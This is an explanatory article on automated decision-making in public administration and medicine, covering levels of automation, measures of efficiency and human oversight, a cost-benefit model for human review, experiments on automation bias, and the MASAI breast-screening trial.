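# Automated decisions: what they save and how much human review they remove

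## Basic ideas of automation, efficiency and human review

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person or a case. Tax agencies use it to settle returns, banks to grant loans and websites to take down posts. The software need not use artificial intelligence. The Swedish National Audit Office surveyed 13 government agencies for *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). These agencies had made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software alone made 121 million of them, about four in five, and none of it used AI. Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s.

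Organisations automate to decide faster, more cheaply and more consistently. In doing so they usually withdraw some of the attention a person used to give each case, which may have been catching mistakes. An office can know fairly well how much it has saved and still know very little about how much attention it has lost. The Swedish auditors found that people got their decisions sooner and administrative costs did not rise, but that the agencies did little to check whether their fully automated decisions were correct.

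### One claim under three set-ups

In a hypothetical case, a parent applies for thirty days of parental benefit. The office has to establish what the parent earns and whether the other parent has already used the days, and then pay or refuse.

Suppose first that the software advises a caseworker. It fetches the records, works out the entitlement and displays a recommendation to pay the claim. The caseworker reads the screen and presses "approve" or "reject", and no money is paid before that. This is a semi-automated decision with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before each decision takes effect. Rejecting a claim that the software recommended paying is an override.

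Now suppose the software decides unless someone stops it. The calculation is the same, but the claim goes onto a list with a release time, such as 6 p.m. tomorrow. A caseworker watches the list and can open or halt any claim on it. If the caseworker is busy at six, the payment goes out anyway. The human is "on the loop", which means they can step in, but decisions go ahead without them.

In the last set-up the software decides alone. The payment goes out within seconds without anyone looking at the claim, so the decision is fully automated and the human is out of the loop. A person may still see the file months later, if the parent appeals or an auditor draws it in a sample, but by then the decision has had its effect.

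In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. When an office is overworked, keeping a human in the loop leads to delays, while keeping a human on the loop leads to unexamined decisions, with no queue to reveal the problem.

Offices mix the set-ups through triage, in which software sorts cases so that some get more human attention than others. For example, software decides plain claims and sends doubtful ones to a caseworker. In the Swedish survey, about 16 million of the 137 million decisions made through processes with some automation still involved a person at some stage. An office can also sort by outcome, letting software approve cases but leaving adverse decisions (those that deny, remove or demand something) to staff.

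What people do can also differ from the formal set-up. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker may notice a payslip that conflicts with the recommendation and approve the recommendation anyway, or may never open the payslip because the recommendation seems to settle the matter. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that graded suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the grade. The EDPS calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner, and recommends that organisations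 treat a system as if it were fully automated when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

Rubber-stamping means approving the machine's output without examining the case. It can have different causes that look the same to an observer. A caseworker who trusts the software too much needs different training or a different screen. One who has only forty seconds per claim may approve everything despite thoroughly distrusting the software, and needs more time.

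### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers developed a finer vocabulary for automation long before benefit offices needed it. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied people who operated underwater vehicles and mechanical arms remotely. Murky water and a slow link made it hard for an operator to guide every movement, so it made sense to let a computer handle short stretches alone. Sheridan and Verplank divided the range from full manual control to full autonomy into ten levels. The table follows the condensed list in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) and adds the parental benefit claim.

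| Level | What the computer does | The benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The caseworker looks everything up and calculates by hand |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Pay in full, pay in part, ask for documents, refuse |
| 3 | Narrows the list | Pay in full or ask for documents |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Pay in full"; the caseworker enters the decision |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | One click and the money leaves |
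| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts | The money leaves at six tomorrow unless someone stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The caseworker gets a notice of each payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The caseworker can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program so determines | The caseworker hears only of claims that the software flags |
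| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | No caseworker hears of the claim |

Advice corresponds to levels 2 to 5, software that acts unless stopped to level 6, and software alone to levels 8 to 10. Level 7 falls between the last two, since a person who learns of every payment can still intervene, but only after it is made. The steps between levels are also uneven. Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes from waiting to acting. From level 7 upwards, the computer's power to act stays the same, and only the person's knowledge of what it does decreases.

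A single number for the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the benefit office, gathering means fetching the earnings record, analysing means computing the entitlement, choosing means deciding whether to pay or refuse, and carrying out means sending the money and the letter.

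The stages matter because an error at an early stage carries through to later ones. Two offices could both be at level 5 because a caseworker approves every payment. In one, the caseworker sees the payslips and the tax record. In the other, software has already chosen which records count and reduced them to a monthly income figure and a green tick. If the software matched the parent to the wrong employer, the caseworker who sees the payslips might notice, but the other has almost no chance, however conscientious, because the software removed the evidence two stages earlier.

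Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) faults the ladder for running along one dimension, as if more automation always meant less human control. It proposes a grid with automation on one axis and control on the other, where a designer can aim for much of both. For example, a benefit system could do every calculation but let the caseworker correct an income figure and recompute on the spot. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors (how people and technical systems work together), object on empirical grounds that models of this family may describe poorly how operators behave in complex real systems. Thomas Sheridan, one of the two inventors of the levels, came to doubt that dividing work between people and machines could become a science. In a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan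 expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

These are good reasons not to predict performance from a level number. The levels and stages are still useful for describing a system, because anyone using them has to specify who acts by default, at which stage, and with what information.

### Kinds of efficiency

"The new system is more efficient" can mean at least half a dozen things, and they do not move together.

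Time per case is the number of staff minutes spent on a case. It tends to fall by less than the share of cases automated, because designers automate what they can and leave people the hard part. Bainbridge (1983) noticed this in industrial process control and argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them. Suppose that 80% of claims are easy and take five minutes each, while the other 20% take thirty, for an average of ten. Software that handles every easy claim removes 80% of the cases but only 40% of the work. The remaining caseworkers see only difficult files, which take thirty minutes each, and if a manager still expects them to take ten, decisions will get worse.

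Throughput is the number of cases decided in a given time, and waiting time is how long the applicant waits for an answer. A claim that needs ten minutes of work can spend three weeks in a queue, so small changes in handling time can have large effects on waiting, even when they save little labour. If an office receives 1,000 claims a day and can decide 950, the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 5,000 after a hundred working days. If the office then cuts the minutes per claim by a tenth, its capacity rises to about 1,055 claims a day and the backlog starts to shrink.

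Staff costs fall only if the time saved leads to fewer paid hours or is used for other useful work. A fall in costs is also hard to attribute to automation. In the Swedish audit, administrative costs fell for all three services examined (parental benefit, personal income tax and learner's driving permits), but the Swedish National Audit Office could tie the fall to automation only for parental benefit. The agencies had not always checked whether automation had the effects they wanted.

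Consistency means treating like cases alike. Software has an advantage here because caseworkers differ in their habits. The auditors found that every Swedish case passed through the same automatic controls, and that common criteria for selecting cases had made even the manual work more uniform, though officers still did not always treat equivalent cases alike. But a programmer who misreads a rule causes errors in every case it applies to, not just in one caseworker's share. The agencies themselves named the translation of legislation into code as a critical factor.

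The last kind of gain is computational and comes from applying one rule to millions of records. Comparing a million people's declared income with their tax records by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly a hundred people working for a year. A computer does it overnight. Counting those hours as a saving would be misleading, because no office would have done the comparison by hand. The comparison also creates new work by producing thousands of mismatches. Each could become a demand for money, and the agency has to decide who, if anyone, will check it before the demand is sent.

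All of these measures can improve while the total burden grows, because an agency's accounts leave out other people's time. Suppose an agency replaces a ten-minute check by a caseworker with an online form that requires applicants to find, scan and upload their own documents, which takes each applicant fifteen minutes more than before. Over 100,000 claims, the agency saves about 16,700 hours and applicants lose 25,000. The agency reports a gain, but it has shifted work to applicants and increased the total by about 8,300 hours. The same thing happens when software sends out doubtful demands that recipients have to disprove, or when errors lead to appeals that another body pays to hear. To show a real saving, an agency must count the time of staff, applicants and appeal bodies, plus the harm from any additional mistakes, rather than staff time alone.

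### How to measure oversight

The crudest measure of oversight is the share of cases that a person sees before the decision takes effect. It needs to be calculated separately for each outcome, since a person who sees 5% of all cases may see every refusal or hardly any. Cases that a person sees only afterwards need a separate count. Sampling is practical where volumes are high, but as the EDPS points out, it reviews decisions after they take effect, so the harm may already have happened, and people outside the sample benefit only if the office uses what it learns to reopen their cases.

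The next figure to ask for is the time available per case, which can often be calculated by dividing a reviewer's working hours by the number of cases. A reviewer with 800 claims in an eight-hour day has an average of 36 seconds for each, even if the manual prescribes more. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, accordingly includes a maximum workload per shift and a measurement of operators' average reaction time.

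A reviewer who sees only the software's recommendation can do little except agree with it. The checklist includes plain-language reasons and a confidence score, which shows how certain the software's output is. The order in which information appears may also matter. In some radiology departments, clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the software's assessment, so the department has an independent judgement to compare with it.

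It is hard to tell from a log whether reviewers have real authority to change a decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, each with a different level of support. The process formally included human review, because advisers had the power to change the result. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

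People usually call human review meaningful when the reviewer has time, information, authority and competence in the subject. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work the EDPS builds on, add that the reviewer must want to reduce the risk to the people concerned. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed may lack this motive even if they meet the other conditions.

The most quoted figure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the system's recommendation. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have been approving recommendations without checking them, but attentive officers would also follow about 95% of recommendations if the system were right about that often.

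The override rate alone is a weak measure of how well human review works. If software errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch one error in ten, they correct 0.5% of cases and miss errors in 4.5%. If the software errs in 0.83% of cases and reviewers catch six errors in ten, they also correct about 0.5%, but miss errors in only about 0.3%.

Telling them apart requires knowing the right answer for at least some cases. An office can have a second person decide a random sample from scratch, without seeing the software's output. It can also plant errors, as airport screening does with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener reacts. The EDPS checklist proposes planting similar anomalies in decision systems and regularly testing how operators decide without the software. Methods like these measure the chance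 that a reviewer catches an error, which matters most in judging whether a review is worth having.

### When a review is worth its cost

That judgement can be written as a short inequality. Suppose software has made a decision and the office is considering whether a person should check it before it takes effect.

The decision is wrong with probability e. If it is wrong, the reviewer notices and corrects it with probability d, and this avoids a loss L, the harm from an error left standing. The average benefit per case is therefore e·d·L. On the other side is the reviewer's time, t minutes at a wage of w per minute. There is a second cost that people tend to forget. With probability 1 − e the software was right, and a reviewer may then spoil a correct decision, with probability f and a loss of M. Review is worth it when

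e·d·L > w·t + (1 − e)·f·M

The figures below are hypothetical. An office has 100,000 cases, its software makes errors in 5% of them, and a reviewer costs 30 euros an hour. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors if they spend ten minutes on each case, but only 10% if they spend thirty seconds.

| | Ten minutes per case | Thirty seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | about 16,700 hours | about 830 hours |
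| Wages | 500,000 euros | 25,000 euros |
| Errors corrected (of 5,000) | 3,000 | 500 |
| Errors left standing | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Wages per corrected error | about 167 euros | 50 euros |

A human reviews every case in both versions, so an official could truthfully say that a human approves each decision. But the quick version saves 95% of the hours and loses five sixths of the corrections.

The quick review still corrects errors more cheaply, at 50 euros each against 167 for the slow one. Whether the slow review is worth it depends on L. Moving from thirty seconds to ten minutes costs an extra 475,000 euros and corrects 2,500 more errors, or 190 euros for each. That is too much if a typical mistake is a 100-euro overpayment that the office can recover later, but well worth spending if it is a wrongly refused benefit that causes a family to miss its rent.

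So far the reviewers have spoiled nothing. Let them now wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, which makes 950 new errors, and let those do as much harm as the old ones. The ten-minute review still comes out well ahead on errors, with 3,000 corrected against 950 made. The thirty-second review would do net harm even if the reviewers worked for free. (In practice f probably falls along with d, since somebody who approves everything spoils nothing. A perfect rubber stamp wastes wages and does no other direct damage.)

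Reviewers' mistakes on correct decisions matter more as software improves. If the software's error rate drops from 5% to 0.5%, careful reviewers who catch 60% of errors will correct 300 in 100,000 cases. They must then wrongly change fewer than about 0.3% of the correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. This is the best argument for removing people from some decisions, and it applies even if doing so saves no wages.

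An office can review some cases and not others, because e and L vary between cases. Suppose the software can identify 10,000 cases that contain 4,000 of the 5,000 errors. Reviewing each of those for ten minutes takes about 1,700 hours and, at the same 60% correction rate, corrects 2,400 errors. This gives four fifths of the benefit of reviewing everything in a tenth of the time. Identifying those cases is the hard part, because software often cannot reliably recognize the limits of its own competence, as the EDPS warns. The errors it makes with confidence stay among the 90,000 cases that nobody reviews.

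L also depends on whose losses the agency counts. A wrong approval costs the agency money, which appears in its accounts. A wrong refusal harms the applicant, and the agency may even record it as a saving. If the agency counts only its own losses, it will conclude that only approvals deserve scrutiny, and its figures will support that conclusion.

The inequality treats d as a fixed number, but experiments suggest that it depends on the time available, the design of the screen and how rarely the machine is wrong. The inequality also treats errors as separate events, which is more accurate for human slips than for software faults. If a faulty rule produces a thousand wrong refusals, a reviewer who recognises the pattern in the first of them and has the authority to halt the system prevents far more than one loss. This is a reason to keep some review even where the case-by-case calculation does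 not justify it. When a common fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 will include at least one affected case about 95% of the time, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors will spot at least one about 84% of the time. Reviewing the sample takes fifty hours at ten minutes a case.

Comparing reviewing the software's decisions with not reviewing them does not show whether the office should use the software at all. In the worked example, 2,000 wrong decisions go out even after 16,700 hours of careful checking, and caseworkers deciding from scratch might have done better or worse. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes is not ready for use, and adding reviewers does not make it ready.

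## Laboratory experiments on what people miss as automation rises

A working office can rarely measure how often its reviewers catch wrong decisions (d in the inequality above) or overturn correct ones (f), because nobody knows the right answer for most of its cases. Experimenters know the answers because they plant the errors themselves or use old cases with a recorded outcome. They can also give one group more automation than another for the same task.

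### Eighteen experiments on one scale

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined such experiments in a meta-analysis. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 on, and asked colleagues for reports not available from publishers. They kept the 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on a relevant measure. These covered fields such as aviation and process control, and most used students as participants.

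There is no common unit for the degree of automation, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems within each experiment. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at one of the four stages, from gathering information to carrying out the action, or if its automation reached a later stage. These rules cannot rank heavy automation of an early stage against light automation of a late one, but none of the 18 experiments included that comparison.

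They ranked the results in the same way, with a tie wherever two systems did not differ significantly. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (complete agreement). If an experiment compares three systems and only the most automated one does significantly better than the others, tau is about 0.82. Tau does not depend on the size of the improvement, so a significant gain of two seconds counts as much as one of two minutes.

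| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | under 0.001 |
| Performance on a second task meanwhile | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload, as participants rate it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is currently doing. A breakdown here means the automation stops altogether and the participant has to take over. More automation helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it stopped. This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The tests are one-sided, meaning they look for an effect only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double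 the p-values, and only the first row would remain below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the point where the losses begin. In six of the experiments, one system only helped people assess the situation while another also chose the action. For these experiments, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once software chooses for them, since making the choice keeps a person aware of the situation. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. But the −0.90 is less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both were by Manzey's group in Berlin, and in one of them the loss began a stage later.

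### One wrong diagnosis after eighteen correct ones

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until something fails, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open. An alarm then comes on, and the participant must work out which of nine faults has occurred and order the matching repair. During the sixty-second repair, the participant controls the affected part by hand. Participants must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. The screen shows tank levels, flow rates and history graphs only when the participant clicks on them, for ten seconds at a time.

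Three groups of 14 participants had an automated aid. For one group it displayed a diagnosis, for another it also listed actions to take, and for the third it also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. The remaining 14 participants worked without an aid. Everyone worked by hand for a first block of 40 minutes. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three blocks before displaying a wrong diagnosis for a nineteenth. The experimenters had told participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Everyone worked by hand again in a final block.

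Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis and 24 did not, so d was 57%. These people had hours of training, an explicit warning and the contradicting data a few clicks away. In the group without an aid, one person in 14 got the same fault wrong.

The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six did in the group that saw only a diagnosis, seven in the group that also saw a list of actions, and five in the group whose aid acted for them. With 14 people per group, only a very large difference would have shown up. When the aid broke down in the final block, the groups that had carried out the repairs themselves kept the oxygen in range better than they had at the start, while the group whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse. The loss of skill thus appeared only when the software carried out the actions rather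 than recommending them.

In decisions about people, a wrong answer from software is usually more dangerous than a breakdown because it is harder to notice. Everybody in a benefit office notices when the software stops, but a screen showing the wrong income looks the same as on any other day. The capsule experiment gives little reason to think a less automated aid protects against this, since a diagnosis alone misled six people out of 14. This fits an argument by Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, that a person can become a passive supervisor as soon as software replaces their own analysis.

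Participants with an aid still made fewer errors overall, misdiagnosing about 2% of the 19 faults compared with about 9% for the group working by hand. They diagnosed nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults correctly, and the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for only one fault. If people kept missing 43% of the aid's errors, the aid could be wrong about one time in five before they made as many errors as the group working by hand. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so a single catastrophic error would invalidate it.

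Manzey and colleagues also recorded what participants looked at. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the data contradicted the aid, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace. The researchers suspect that the people who missed it looked at the readings without taking them in. An office that checks reviews by logging which documents its caseworkers open would have counted those 11 as thorough.

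### Earlier errors and time to object

People check an automated aid's advice more carefully after it has been wrong. In earlier experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an aid, and those who had never seen it fail were more inclined to accept diagnoses unchecked. Manzey and colleagues examined this with the same kind of task in a second experiment with 88 students. The aid gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before the critical error, and half of the participants had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Failures affected participants more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. Participants' answers to questions right after the critical error suggested three separate reasons for following the wrong diagnosis. Some had not checked everything, some had looked without noticing the contradiction, and some had noticed it and trusted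 the aid anyway.

These findings support planting errors in real work, as airport screening does. They also suggest that oversight may weaken as software improves, because reviewers who never encounter an error have nothing to keep them suspicious.

Whether a system acts on confirmation or after a fixed wait may also affect how carefully people check it. In the first capsule experiment, the aid that carried out repairs acted as soon as the participant confirmed. People using it ordered repairs after 21 seconds on average, against 28 in the other two groups, although all three saw the same diagnosis. They also skipped more of the laborious checks on the most complex faults. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues used a similar aid that waited for a fixed period and then acted unless someone vetoed it. Its users spent more time checking than people who had to carry out the recommended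 actions themselves, and they coped better when the aid broke down. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and practice make the Lorenz result hard to interpret. One plausible reading is that people hurry when a quick click ends the task, but have no reason to when the wait is fixed. That advantage of a fixed wait would probably disappear for a caseworker with two hundred claims due for release at the same time.

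### Nuclear operators and a stuck valve

Students who learned a task the day before may behave differently from people who have done it for years. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and that those four show no consistent pattern. With more automation, routine performance was worse among military staff working outside their expertise, no different in two experiments, one of them with air traffic controllers, and better among airline pilots.

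In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief valves at four degrees of automation, starting from manual. One valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another to compensate, first during the test and again when later disturbances struck the plant. More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure, and their situation awareness rose.

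In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the lumberjack effect, arguing that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve failed, but the software supporting the crew still worked, and it may well have helped them deal with the broken valve. They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during a failure. Its awareness questionnaire asked which readings mattered, which an experienced operator may know without knowing their current values. With eight crews per condition, the study could have missed a real effect. The operators also reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased, a result that Wickens and colleagues thought deserved more weight.

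In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis much more statistical power, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They have since argued that the operators' ratings could reflect unfamiliarity with new software, and that human factors research defines automation failure too narrowly. In several air accidents, for example, the automation followed its programming but acted on false sensor readings.

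The extra data largely resolve the concern about sample size, but not the objection about the valve. The nuclear experiment shows that experienced crews can use a highly automated aid without losing track of what the plant is doing, but not that they would notice if the aid were wrong. Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment provides better evidence on that question. They tested airline pilots with two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft, and the pilots showed automation bias despite their professional experience. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that recommended a response did more harm than the one that only identified where the ice was.

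### Case files with and without a risk score

The capsule's gauges show whether a valve is stuck, but decisions about people often rest on a prediction that nobody can check at the time. In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial use a score for the risk that the person will be rearrested or fail to appear. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested how such a score changes human predictions.

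Researchers first built a risk score from the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released, 29.8% of whom violated the terms of their release. The score used five facts: age, type of offence, previous failures to appear, number of prior arrests and number of prior convictions. When comparing a defendant who violated the terms with one who did not, it ranked the violator higher 67% of the time, about as well as scores in actual use. The researchers then recruited 554 people through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each person read 25 short profiles, which contained the same five facts plus race and gender, and estimated the risk in steps of ten percentage points. Participants were randomly assigned to see the score or not.

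Participants earned a reward of 1 − (p − o)² for each prediction p, where o is 1 if the defendant violated the terms and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 70% earned 0.91 if the defendant violated the terms and 0.51 if not. Green and Chen also counted false positives, using 50% as the threshold for calling a defendant a risk.

| Who predicted | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
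| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score improved people's predictions, but people with the score did worse than the score alone. They matched it in 41% of predictions, and tended to be less accurate when they departed from it. Only 24% of them earned more than they would have by following the score on the same defendants. Overruling an aid they would have done better to follow is the harm that f stands for in the inequality. People in the capsule made the opposite mistake, following an aid they should have overruled.

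Participants also could not tell how well they were doing. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to predict, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the defendants they had seen. They predicted above the score 30% of the time for black defendants and 22% of the time for white defendants. Race did not significantly explain departures from the score once Green and Chen controlled for other facts, such as prior arrests and convictions. The score already included those facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

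Two features of the design limit the case against human judgement. First, the task was very hard. If the defendants in the experiment violated their terms at the same rate as those in the full data, anyone who entered 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant who saw the score. Second, the profiles gave participants almost no information that the score lacked. An override can improve on software when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, as a judge who has heard from the defendant's lawyer may.

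### What carries over to caseworkers, doctors and judges

Real judges can respond to a risk score quite differently from the online participants, who put more weight on the score than on their own judgement. Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory for pretrial decisions in 2011. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell back towards its old level.

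Judges also have to weigh the risk of a new offence against a person's liberty, and a risk score can change how they weigh the two even while it makes their predictions more accurate. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) found that participants who saw risk scores became more risk-averse about granting government loans. The 2019 experiment could not have detected such a change because it rewarded only accurate predictions.

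The capsule task is closer to the work of a doctor who receives a computer's diagnosis and can check it against the scans. People in that task skipped checks or looked without noticing the error, and clinicians probably do the same. But a hospital cannot take its own value of d from the literature, because the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about a fifth to three quarters even among similar students doing similar tasks. Many experiments also fit several automation failures into a few hours, and people usually detect later failures better than the first, so the results tend to overstate how well reviewers would detect errors they meet once a month.

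The largest difference between the capsule experiment and casework may be whether people find out about their mistakes. In the capsule, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so the participant learned within about a minute that something was wrong. When a caseworker approves a wrong refusal, the file closes as usual. Unless the applicant appeals and someone tells the caseworker the result, the caseworker never experiences the kind of failure that made the students more careful.

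## Breast cancer screening with fewer human readings

Breast screening programmes can learn which of their decisions were wrong, because a dangerous cancer that the readers miss usually surfaces later and ends up in a cancer registry. Researchers can therefore measure how errors change when software removes part of the human review. The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden in which software decided how many radiologists read each scan.

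### Two readers, or one reader and a score

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists, doctors who interpret medical images, read every screening mammogram. They recall the woman for further tests if they find something suspicious, and they can refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again and decide together. Double reading finds slightly more cancers than single reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis that found 0.44 more per 1,000 women, or one for roughly every 2,300 second readings. Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to keep up double reading.

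Half the women in MASAI had ordinary double reading without AI. For the other half, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Two radiologists also read the 0.7% of scans that the program failed to score.

Radiologists saw the score in the worklist and on the monitor. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious spots on the image. Radiologists were told to read the scan without these marks first and switch them on at the end. This let them form their own view of the image, although they already knew the score.

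Radiologists made every recall decision. The program flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of the flagged women.

### Results for 105,915 women

The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Sixteen radiologists read the scans, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read, so a difference in skill between the groups' readers is unlikely to explain the results. The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the counts of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

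| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women, with almost the same number of false positives. The increase in cancers found was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

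Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be aggressive, and they were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in return for the saved work. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. An increase of more than 18% is therefore unlikely, which is just within the limit. Lund University announced the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, which is correct as a count, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial shows that the saving in work did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it is still unclear whether AI reduces their number.

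### About 970 hours of reading

The researchers did not time the readings, but Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, the 48,444 readings saved come to about 970 hours, or six months of full-time reading for one radiologist. A programme would save about 18 hours for every 1,000 women screened.

The remaining readings may take longer than the ones that were eliminated, because a radiologist who knows that no colleague will look at a scan might slow down, and checking the program's marks takes time. Still, the average reading in the AI group would have had to take about 130 seconds instead of 72 to cancel out the time saved. The group also had 83 more recalls for further tests, but each of these would have had to take nearly twelve hours of a radiologist's time to do the same. The price of the software offsets more of the saving, and Hernström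 and colleagues left cost-effectiveness to a separate analysis.

### Why the second reading was worth so little

There was almost no cancer to find in most second readings. Lång and colleagues divided the first 39,996 women in the AI group by score. The last column of the table uses their assumption of 50 readings an hour.

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
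|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | about 5,000 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 14 | about half an hour |

A second reader for the scans with scores of 1 to 7 would have spent another 600 hours looking for anything the first had missed. In terms of the inequality, the software made it possible to remove review where e, the chance of an error, was tiny and keep it where e was large. An office with 10,000 identifiably risky cases could use the same kind of triage, but here researchers tested whether the software could identify the risky cases.

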